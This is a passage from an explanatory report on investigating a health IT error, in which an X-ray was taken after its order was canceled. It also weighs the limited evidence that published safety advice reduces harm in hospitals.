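The hospital should first preserve the evidence. The Joint Commission advises gathering information as soon as possible from the people involved, IT staff and the vendor. Neither alert covers saving what was on the screen, which is worth doing because a list of pending X-rays changes constantly and a software update can alter its layout. IT staff could export the times of the order, the cancellation and the technician's actions, note the software version, and re-create both screens with a test patient.

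The investigators would then interview the clinician and the technician. Castro and colleagues list nine root cause questions that helped them recognize the role of health IT. One is about the intended process, which here means whether a canceled order should disappear from the technician's list at once. Another is whether the necessary information was available when needed. If the log showed that the cancellation reached the technician's screen three minutes before the X-ray, the technician probably overlooked it. If the list refreshed only every ten minutes, the technician may have had no chance to see it.

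None of the nine questions covers what the technician expected of the screen, so the interviewer should add one that does. It is unclear from the published account whether anything else pointed to the mistake, so the technician's decision would be graded "cannot tell". Comparing the order with the patient's diagnosis might have helped, but checking the patient's wristband would not have, because the patient matched the order.

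The investigators could code the event under at least two dimensions: the interface, because the wrong room was easy to click, and workflow and communication, because the cancellation arrived too late. The alert recommends displaying the patient's identity clearly at every step. The hospital could also have the software recheck an order's status just before the technician starts. Staff should try the change on test patients before introducing it, and afterward count how many X-rays are still taken after a cancellation. They can get that count from the system logs even if nobody files a report.

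An unnecessary chest X-ray would not normally qualify as a sentinel event, so a PSO would be the better place to report it.

### Evidence that the advice reduces harm

Nobody appears to have compared harm in hospitals that followed these recommendations with harm in hospitals that did not. Castro and colleagues visited four medical centers and found close cooperation between clinical, IT and safety staff, and strong support from leaders. But the team had found these centers through referrals, and all four had mature, well-functioning systems. Because the team had no less successful hospitals for comparison, it's impossible to tell from the visits whether these practices made care safer. The AI certification is too new to have produced evidence of its effect on safety.

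Sentinel events are also too rare to show whether the advice works. The 120 events amount to about 34 a year, or roughly one for every 580 organizations that the Joint Commission accredits or certifies. At that rate, a typical hospital would report none for decades whether or not it followed the advice. Less serious events are more common, but their counts also depend on how readily staff report them.

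A better test would use outcomes that do not depend on reporting, such as prescribing errors found by chart review or the share of dangerous test orders that a system accepts. Researchers could introduce a recommendation at some hospitals earlier than at others and compare the results.
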